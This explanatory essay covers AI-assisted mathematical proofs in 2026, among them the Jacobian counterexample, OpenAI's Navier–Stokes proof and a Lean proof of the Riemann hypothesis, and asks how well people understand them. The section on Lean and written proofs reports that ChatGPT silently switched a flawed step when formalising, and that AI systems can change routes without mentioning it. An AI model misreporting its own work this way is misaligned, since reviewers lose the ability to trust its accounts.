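The one-variable formula 2x + 1 has the same slope everywhere, and you can always work back from its output to its input. You can't do this with x², whose slope varies, because 2 and −2 both give 4. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed a similar rule for polynomial formulas in several variables, with the slope replaced by the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the formulas stretch or shrink volume near each point. He conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can always work back from the outputs to the inputs.

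On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full. Three numbers x, y and z go in, and three come out:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). You can check this by hand. For the second input, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

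Here the whole proof fits on a page, and anyone who knows school algebra can check most of it, but it wasn't clear where the formulas came from or why they worked. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, complained about this in Roytburg (2026), *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. People could check that the result was correct, he said, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

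A geometric explanation came quickly. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits Gallagher with an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and Speyer with the explanation on 23 July. Speyer's explanation uses tangent lines to a curve. From a point outside a circle, you can draw two tangents to the circle. If you describe each point by one of its tangents and a distance along that tangent, the same point has two descriptions, even though a small change to either description always gives a different point. Alpöge's formulas use a more elaborate version of this idea, which Gao extended to every dimension above two. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

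AI helped people with some of this work. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang with a geometric account posted one day after the counterexample, and notes that he too had found the account using AI.

A person could plausibly have found the counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the expression x + x²y, extends it in the simplest way to x + x²y + x³z, and arrives at essentially Alpöge's formulas. This is easier in hindsight, because someone who knows a counterexample exists will search with more confidence. Still, the counterexample was quite close to ideas people already had, even though it had seemed to come from nowhere.

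In October, de Bondt used Alpöge's counterexample to build counterexamples to a related conjecture (*Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, 2026).

In August, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and a document, written by a model, describing how each proof came together. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that the document draws on unpublished records of the model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the account is true, though even an invented account could help them understand the mathematics.

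### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In July, Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Seven weeks later, on 8 September, OpenAI released a 166-page proof.

Mathematicians have long wondered whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids can't, because they are made of molecules, so such a "blow-up" would be a breakdown of the equations. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

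OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* claims that, for any positive viscosity, a smooth outside force can set a fluid moving from rest and make its speed grow without limit by time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts only within a limited region and for a limited time. A propeller is an everyday example of an outside force, but this force is designed to produce the blow-up.

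That establishes C and D, two of the four alternatives in the official description of the prize problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who say "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the problem for a fluid with no such force. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved the problem. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and reached a proof 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. People chose the problems, moved agents between problems, and used an AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups.

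The main picture in the proof is not hard to follow. The fluid forms a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks. When a ten-thousandth of the time is left, the core is roughly 100 times narrower and shorter than at the start, and the fluid in it moves roughly 100 times as fast. Its volume is then a millionth of what it was. Energy depends on volume times speed squared, so it falls to about a hundredth even as the speed heads for infinity. (The core shrinks slightly less in length than in width, which this estimate ignores.)

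The difficulty is keeping the force smooth, since any flow satisfies the equations if you allow whatever force is needed to produce it. In a ring around the core, the vortex on its own would need a force that grows without limit. The proof fills this ring with small oscillating pulses whose motion supplies the missing push, then uses many further corrections to remove the remaining errors.

OpenAI's paper explains this picture in a few pages and outlines the proof in 18 more. In September, two weeks after the release, experts still found it very hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it has been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper "is not written for humans" and doesn't show which parts are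 important and which are routine, though he believes it could help the field after serious rewriting. Few mathematicians doubted the theorem, because Lean had accepted the proof. But Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins told Science News, in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it yet.

Some of the gap between proof and understanding comes from competition, and would shrink if people had less reason to hurry. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on closely related equations, using several AI models. They had an AI proof about fluids without viscosity by 15 August, and Lean accepted it a week later. Buckmaster called the first version "the most horrendous I have ever read". The two wanted weeks to make it readable, but published on 7 September after word of their work had reached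 OpenAI. He apologised for the published version, calling it "AI slop". Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were now using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way.

The ideas also draw on earlier work by mathematicians. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They had spent years producing blow-ups by adding together an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the outside forces they used were not smooth enough to count for the prize. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies having seen his work before its release.

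Within weeks, mathematicians began reworking the proof so that people could follow it. Two of them, at Fudan University in Shanghai, rewrote the construction of the vortex in Lei and Ren (2026), *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*. They claim no original mathematics, but they found a simpler model that makes the core easier to understand. Their version takes about 180 pages to cover roughly 80 of OpenAI's. A companion paper from November, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the pulses.

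Other specialists were already finding out what the vortex depends on. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol studied flows of the same general shape driven by analytic forces, which are smooth forces whose values in one small region determine them everywhere else. Such a flow does not blow up, so OpenAI's construction needs the freedom that an ordinary smooth force allows. Experts could hardly have worked this out just from knowing that the Lean file had passed its check.

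By November, people partly understood the proof. Maynard's and Gómez-Serrano's verdicts described the paper fairly in September, but they don't show that people can't understand its contents.

### Did Lean check the written proof?

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a small example of how a written proof and its Lean version can differ, as OpenAI's do. The example is a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

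Such switches happen because of how people judge success. If the AI system only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, it can get past a wrong step by finding another route, and it doesn't have to mention the change.

Bastounis and colleagues then compare two passages in OpenAI's proof with the Lean code. The first estimates the size of a function from its derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on). The written version needs four more levels of derivatives than its result covers, while the Lean version needs five more, which makes the Lean result weaker. The second passage bounds an effect of pressure, but the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument.

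They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They advise mathematicians to referee the written proof as they would any other. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The paper's examples establish the mismatch, but it seems less serious for the theorem than the title might suggest. The Lean proof reaches its conclusion with five levels, so if the written estimate were wrong, a reader could probably repair it with Lean's. The mismatch matters more for understanding, because Lean has not checked the written steps. Detailed rewritings such as Lei and Ren's help because they give other specialists a full argument to check.

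### Hundreds of results at once

In early October OpenAI released hundreds of results, and reports disagree on the number. The Next Web reported 722 manuscripts, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and says mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". These numbers may differ because more than one manuscript can cover the same result. Some reports give 377 results, but it is unclear which ones they include.

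Many but not all of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reported in November that people had also found flaws in some of the Lean proofs, such as non-standard assumptions.

This release is better evidence than any single proof that understanding will fall behind. Nine mathematicians digested the unit distance proof. Giving 706 results the same attention would require filling more than 6,000 places on such teams, and each field has a limited number of experts. Most of the results could go unread for years, even if each might be quite easy to understand. But many probably don't deserve nine people's time, and AI can help explain them, as it did with the Jacobian counterexample.

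### Navier–Stokes without the force

On 20 November, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They claim that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. If they are right, this is the result most mathematicians wanted.

Their proof depends on a numerical certificate, a computer calculation that others need to check it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that, according to the paper's online repository, the certificate had yet to be released as of about 25 November. Until it is released, outsiders can read the argument but can't confirm all of it, so this claim is less certain than OpenAI's weaker one. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reported that the two had again published before final editing because they feared others would overtake them.

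In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's results by how well people had digested them. He put first a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that a fluid without viscosity can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's agents had settled the same question in September. Humans can read the new proof, and it also has a Lean version. Tao put the Navier–Stokes paper second and the Riemann proof last.

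The table shows where the main results stood in late November 2026.

| Result | Length | Machine-checked? | Readable? | Who has explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (1976) | 1,936 cases | Yes | The plan is, but not all the cases | Appel and Haken explained the plan |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016) | About 200 terabytes | Yes | No | Nobody has explained why the limit is 7,825 |
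| Unit distance disproof (May 2026) | 14,831 lines in one Lean version | Yes, assuming two older results | Yes, in its digested form | Alon and colleagues |
| Jacobian counterexample (July 2026) | Three formulas | Yes | Yes | Speyer, Jiang and Gao |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September 2026) | 166 pages | Yes, but the Lean and written proofs differ | With great difficulty | Lei and Ren, for the construction of the vortex |
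| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November 2026) | 79 pages | Not fully, as the numerical certificate was missing | Partly | Only Alpöge and Buckmaster, in their own paper |

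## Does anyone understand the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis?

As of 2 December 2026, mathematicians only partly understand the proof. They can explain its plan and how it ends, but nobody has published a full account of its hardest step that others have checked. They are still almost certain that the hypothesis is true, because several independent programs have accepted the formal proof.

### What the hypothesis claims

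A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to any given number. For the first trillion whole numbers, it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of the number you are counting up to. For a trillion, the square root is a million and the exact limit is about 1.1 million.

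Bernhard Riemann arrived at the hypothesis by studying the zeta function. To calculate it for an input s, you add up 1/1ˢ, 1/2ˢ, 1/3ˢ and so on. SciLogs' *What is the Riemann Hypothesis?* gives the example of s = 2, where the sum approaches π²/6, or about 1.645. You can get the same number from the primes alone by multiplying together p²/(p² − 1) for every prime p, which starts 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 × 49/48. So the zeta function contains information about the primes even though it is defined without them.

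The input can also be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and so marks a point on a plane. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to inputs for which the sum doesn't approach a finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It is also zero at infinitely many other points, all with a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line.

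Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in the prime estimate. If the zero has real part 1/2, the wave's height grows roughly like the square root of x, the number you are counting up to. If it has real part 3/4, the height grows roughly like x to the power 3/4. When x is a trillion, that is a billion instead of a million. So a single zero to the right of the line would eventually spoil the estimate.

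The *generalised* Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in regular sequences, such as the primes that end in 7. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory assuming the generalised version, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. A proof of the generalised version turns all those results into theorems.

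### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website along with the 17 million lines of Lean, in roughly 175,000 files. There was no paper. Shares in Anthropic, his employer, had started trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied that it had a cynical explanation. The checks described below don't depend on whether his denial is true.

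Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem from 6 October to 16 November, CzechCrunch reported. Alpöge set the direction, starting from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a new way to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's argument relies on zeros that count more than once. The polynomial (x − 1)³ has a triple zero at x = 1, which you can detect by differentiating, because its first two derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if you can build one with a triple zero at every point you are interested in, there are at most four such points. More repeats at each point would lower this limit for the same degree.

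You can't differentiate a whole number, so this trick doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge's substitute is a chain of *theta lifts*, which are a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repeat. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain should be, which he expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The number of lifts should be about the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to one million would need about a thousand lifts.

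Alpöge said he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, the area of number theory where much of the argument takes place. For the parts that Claude worked out, he paraphrased a machine-written summary and warned that his descriptions "might make zero sense". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Terence Tao noted that there is at least a human author to consult. But Alpöge was still learning the parts that Claude worked out.

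This was still much more collaborative than most of OpenAI's October results. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge gave Claude repeated expert guidance, whereas OpenAI used a single prompt for most problems.

Alpöge's note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many outlets reported as the length of the proof. On 23 November he wrote on X that the figure was a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* and HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He also wrote that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that much of the material might be unnecessary. The page count is therefore not evidence of how much there is to understand.

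### How people checked it

On the day of the release, Hindustan Times expected a review of the code to take weeks. The main checks took about a day.

1. **Building the code.** Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the files himself, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon did so after him. Dozens of others followed and got the same exported proof.
2. **Comparing the statement.** Volunteers wrote a small file that states the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib's definitions. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the same statement.
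3. **Checking the logic.** Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, and so did several independently written checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

The volunteers ran these checkers on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the statement in full.

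Sutherland kept a public log. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported that by 22 November all 175,187 modules had compiled and passed another checker, while a repeat run of the official kernel and an end-to-end check were still in progress. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that by the end of the month people had raised minor technical and terminological complaints but had documented no serious errors.

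The proof can now be wrong only if several independently written checkers share a fault or Mathlib's experts misread the definition of a famous function. James Maynard of Oxford told the New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the result, as Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reported. The later checks give reason to be more certain than that.

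### What exactly has been proved

The joint statement certifies the original hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. The five main theorems in Alpöge's library also cover the generalised hypothesis for every Dirichlet L-function. Comparison programs matched all five to their stated forms. The library doesn't cover wider families of L-functions, although Alpöge expects the method to extend further.

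On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to some of those wider families, the Dedekind zeta functions of totally real and CM fields. An independent check the next day found that the code compiles but takes three outside results as axioms. Root.cz notes that somebody still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems, so this extension is less secure than the original proof.

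The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, requires more than a passed check. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December.

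### The argument in outline

The proof considers a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to some number X. Mathematicians know roughly what this sum should be, and the question is how far it can stray from that value. The plan has three steps:

1. Show that the sum can't stray far in one direction, for example that it never falls far below its expected value.
2. Deduce that there are no zeros to the right of the line.
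3. Deduce that there are none to the left either.

The second step works because a wave that rises far above zero also falls far below it. If the error never goes far in one direction, it can't contain a tall wave, so there can't be a zero to the right of the line, which would produce one. Several waves could cancel out for a while, but a standard theorem shows they can't do so forever.

Other proofs also use a limit on a sum to show that a region has no zeros. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) began with its author's idea and a first proof written by an OpenAI model. It limits one such sum to roughly X to the power 599/600. The exponent is barely below 1, so the limit rules out zeros only in a thin strip. An OpenAI preprint dated 30 September had already claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alpöge and Claude needed a limit strong enough to lower that number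 to 1/2.

The third step uses a symmetry that Riemann knew. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so a zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7. The second step has shown that there are no zeros at 0.7, so there can't be any at 0.3. The same reasoning rules out every other position off the line, so all the zeros must lie on it.

Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step, and a student of complex analysis can learn the last two in an afternoon. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published drafts that explain the core argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, a central idea in the drafts is to build mathematical objects that are divisible by a great deal but can't be very large, and to use the conflict between these properties.

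A much older and simpler argument shows how such a tension can limit the primes. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. The formula for this number is

(20 × 19 × 18 × … × 11) / (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1).

The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 appear on the top of the fraction, and nothing on the bottom can cancel them, so the result, 184,756, must be divisible by their product, 46,189. (It is exactly four times as large.) Even someone who didn't know which numbers between 10 and 20 are prime would therefore know that the primes there can't multiply to more than 184,756. This limits how many primes there can be, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number.

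The same reasoning works with 2n in place of 20, but it gives limits far too loose for the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof needs a limit accurate to about the square root of X. To get it, Alpöge and Claude replaced the simple counting formula with objects built from elliptic curves (a type of cubic curve that number theorists have studied for over a century) and theta functions.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

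Anthropic's Luke Sernau and his colleagues, again using Claude, published two shorter versions of the proof on 25 November. One has about 76,000 lines, and the other, written to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Including comments and blank lines, the totals are 113,000 and 477,000, according to HeadTopics' *Riemann hypothesis: Claude cuts AI proof by more than 99%*, a summary of a report by the German technology site heise online. The new formalisation keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent checks.

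A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years to read the original 17.4 million lines. The 300,000-line version would take about 104 working days, and the 76,000-line version about 26.

But someone who spent those 26 days reading might still not understand the proof. The version meant for readers is four times as long as the shortest one, because explaining a step usually takes more room than getting the kernel to accept it. A reader can also confirm every line without seeing why the result holds. Anyone can check that 46,189 times 4 is 184,756, but unless they notice that nothing cancels the four primes, they won't know that the same thing happens when you choose 20 things from 40.

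Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that people who understand the proof may be able to build new theories and conjectures on it, as HeadTopics reports. He expected mathematicians to shorten it to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and possibly under 1,000.

Two texts near the lower end of that range appeared within days. Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a 1,155-page atlas of the proof, and a project called rh-lean-roadmap published a 1,687-page account. Both let readers follow the mathematics step by step and connect it to the Lean code. However, AI did much of the writing, and no independent person had reviewed either text in full by the end of November.

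This progress was very fast. On 20 November the only things to read were the code and a note whose author disclaimed part of it. By the end of the month a mathematically trained reader could choose between a 15-step explanation and two texts of more than a thousand pages. Olga Holtz's short account of the central argument, which MeteoWeb reported, followed on 2 December. An essay in Defector, *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, claimed that Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof, but it didn't name any of them, so this is weaker evidence than the texts themselves.

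Axiom's extension may also be evidence of understanding, since people who understand a method can usually apply it to new cases, but an AI system could adapt the code without any person understanding why it works. Better evidence would be a mathematician who can explain at a blackboard where the bound comes from and answer questions about what would happen if part of the argument changed.

### Was it right to publish?

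Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times it was "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released the proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told Nature the release was "garbled" and Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes both of them and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said mathematics is about the question "why?" and the release "doesn't answer it at all".

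Before proof checkers, other mathematicians relied on the author to have checked the details, so an author who didn't understand a proof shouldn't have claimed it was correct. Lean has largely removed that reason for waiting to understand a proof before announcing it. Conrad's criticism is stronger if a mathematician also owes colleagues an explanation. Sernau and his colleagues needed only five days to produce something less than half a percent as long, so waiting a week would have saved other people a lot of trouble. Alpöge has admitted that he should have cleaned up the code, and said he ran into unexpected difficulties when he tried.

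On the other hand, the release let people outside Anthropic start work at once. If Alpöge had waited until he had mastered everything himself, which could have taken months or years, Rubinstein and Naskręcki might have written their explanations later. He also decided against attaching a long machine-written paper because he thought it would be unreadable. That seems reasonable, given the trouble readers had with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

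Maynard was delighted to see the hypothesis settled, though a proof by AI struck him as "slightly unsatisfying", and he pointed out that nobody fully understood it yet. He also told Nature that the proof could rank among the highest achievements in mathematics once people understand it properly. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile gave one reason, telling Scientific American that if the proof is correct and people come to understand it, it would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

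Tao was more worried. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and comparing it to strip-mining a landscape. Famous problems are useful partly because people invent new ideas while failing to solve them. If a machine finds the answer first, mathematicians may lose some of those ideas, even if they later fully understand the proof. That loss is different from the proof being incomprehensible.

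### A proof that people could read

On the same day as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models, Torres writes. Masullo says the draft is far from ready, according to Zvi.

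Specialists could read Masullo's draft from the start, but it does not yet prove the theorem. Alpöge's code does, although at first nobody could explain how. A human-readable argument can therefore be much weaker evidence for a theorem than code that no one has read. This is not a fair contest between human and machine, though, since Masullo had not chosen to publish an unfinished draft in a hurry.

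### Which grade of incomprehension is it?

The proof is *not yet understood*. Its original length isn't evidence that it is beyond human understanding, because Claude and a few people cut more than 99% of it in five days, and nobody knows how much more can be cut.

The proof also seems to use familiar mathematics. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. Few people know all of that, and perhaps no one ever will in the detail the proof requires. But each of these areas already has specialists, so mathematicians could come to understand the proof together, as they do the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

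The chain of theta lifts is the part of the proof that mathematicians are most likely to fail to understand. Its length grows with X, and Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length. If specialists spend a year on it and can confirm every step but still can't explain why a chain of that length gives the right bound, there will be a much stronger case that part of the proof is beyond human understanding in practice. After twelve days there is little sign of that, and a 15-step explanation of the core argument is already circulating.

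## Could there be proofs or designs that no human could ever understand?

Some proofs are too long for any human to read, because there is no computable limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof. But many of these proofs are too long for machines as well, and a proof that is too long to read in one language may take only a page in another. Nobody has shown that an AI could produce a proof or design that people could not understand even in principle. Several arguments suggest that it could, but each has a serious reply.

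### Proofs have no maximum length

Suppose you had a formula that took the length of any statement and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. The formula could grow as fast as you like, provided a computer can calculate it. You could then decide whether any statement is a theorem:

1. Calculate the maximum length for that statement.
2. List every string of symbols up to that length.
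3. Check whether any of the strings is a valid proof of the statement.
4. If none of them is, conclude that the statement has no proof.

This would be extremely slow, but it would always finish. In the 1930s, however, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that for any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide which statements have proofs. So the formula can't exist. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both facts this argument needs.

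Suppose you guess that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most 2ⁿ symbols. Some theorems will be exceptions, and the same is true for any faster-growing limit that a program can compute. Each limit must have infinitely many exceptions, because a program could store a finite list of them and raise the limit to cover them.

Logicians can also write down particular examples. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) sketches a method. Take the statement "This statement has no proof shorter than a googolplex of symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If it had a shorter proof, checking that proof would prove the statement false, and the system would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, the statement is true and has no short proof. It does have a very long one, which lists every string below that length and confirms that none proves the statement.

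But the previous paragraph is itself a short argument that the statement is true. It assumes that the system is consistent, which the system can't prove about itself. Adding this assumption lets us avoid a proof more than a googolplex symbols long.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In 1936, Kurt Gödel stated his speed-up theorem, according to which some proofs become far shorter in a stronger system of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic makes general claims only about numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also make them about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. For each level, there is a theorem that can be proved in k steps one level up, for some number k, but needs more than 2ᵏ steps at the original level. The same is true if 2ᵏ is replaced by any other computable function of k, however fast it grows.

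Gödel never published a proof of his claim about proof lengths, which measures length in steps. In 1952 and 1971, other logicians proved the version that measures length in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gives what Buss calls the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own version.

The philosopher George Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, found an example that doesn't refer to its own proof. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, writes out its five premises. You can picture the last two as a row of dominoes: the first domino falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. The other three premises define a function f:

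- f(n, 1) = 2 for every n.
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

The conclusion is that domino number f(5, 5) falls. The third rule lets you calculate each row of the table below from the row above it. For example, f(3, 4) = f(2, f(3, 3)) = f(2, 16) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
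| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |
| f(5, x) | 2 | 4 | a stack of 65,536 twos | far larger |

A stack of three twos means 2 to the power 2², which is 16. A stack of five twos is already a number with 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is much larger than a stack of 65,536 twos.

In first-order logic, the proof more or less has to go through the numbers one at a time. Ketland explains that it has to turn f(5, 5) into an ordinary numeral by writing "the next number after" again and again. The number of symbols this takes is at least the value of a stack of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below. Aaronson cites an estimate that no observable process in the universe can involve more than about 10¹²² bits, so no person or machine will ever write this proof down.

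In second-order logic, you can talk about the whole row at once. Define the row as everything that belongs to every set containing 1 and, with each number, the next one. Then argue like this:

1. Call n *safe* if f(n, x) is in the row whenever x is.
2. The number 1 is safe, because f(1, x) starts at 2 and goes up in twos.
3. If n is safe, so is n + 1. The value f(n + 1, 1) is 2, which is in the row, and each later value is f(n, something already in the row).
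4. So 2, 3, 4 and 5 are safe, and f(5, 5) is in the row.
5. Every domino in the row falls, so domino f(5, 5) falls.

The proof takes a page or two when written out in full. *Boolos Curious Inference* divides it into fourteen lemmas, which the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verifies quickly.

So a proof can be out of reach for everyone in one language and easy in another. In *A Lost Proof*, Benzmüller and Kerber describe the long version as the result of arguing at too low a level. Until recently, automated provers needed people to supply the right level. In *An Exploration of Variants of Boolos' Curious Inference* (2022), Benzmüller and three colleagues gave the problem to such programs, which found the short proof and all its lemmas, but only after people had given them suitable shorthand. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) needed to supply only one or two definitions.

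Aaronson gives a less exotic example. You can't put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes without two of them sharing, and a child can see why. But if you write the problem as a list of yes-or-no conditions, one for each pigeon and hole, standard search programs try one placement after another and would effectively never finish. Researchers have proved that for large classes of such programs, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

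But we shouldn't expect gains like Boolos's from every AI proof. Lean already lets its users reason about sets, sets of sets and so on, so moving to second-order logic wouldn't shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A shorter proof would need better definitions, better arguments or new axioms. We would need a reason to believe any new axiom, and the stronger system would still have theorems whose proofs are out of reach.

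### Between what people can read and what machines can check

The first-order proof of Boolos's conclusion is too long for machines as well, so it gives AI no advantage over us. AI can surpass us only with proofs that are short enough for a machine but too long for a person.

A proof can be far too long for people to read and still be short enough for computers to check. At ten seconds a line during working hours, one person could read about 29 million lines in a 40-year career, and a thousand people could read about 29 billion. The Pythagorean triples proof is much longer than that, but a computing cluster can check it.

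Nobody knows how many important theorems are in this range and have no shorter explanation. To show that a theorem has none, you would have to rule out every short proof. For a limit of 1,000 symbols this is possible in principle, because there are only finitely many strings to check. But even an alphabet of two symbols gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, and Aaronson points out that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before a computer had checked them all.

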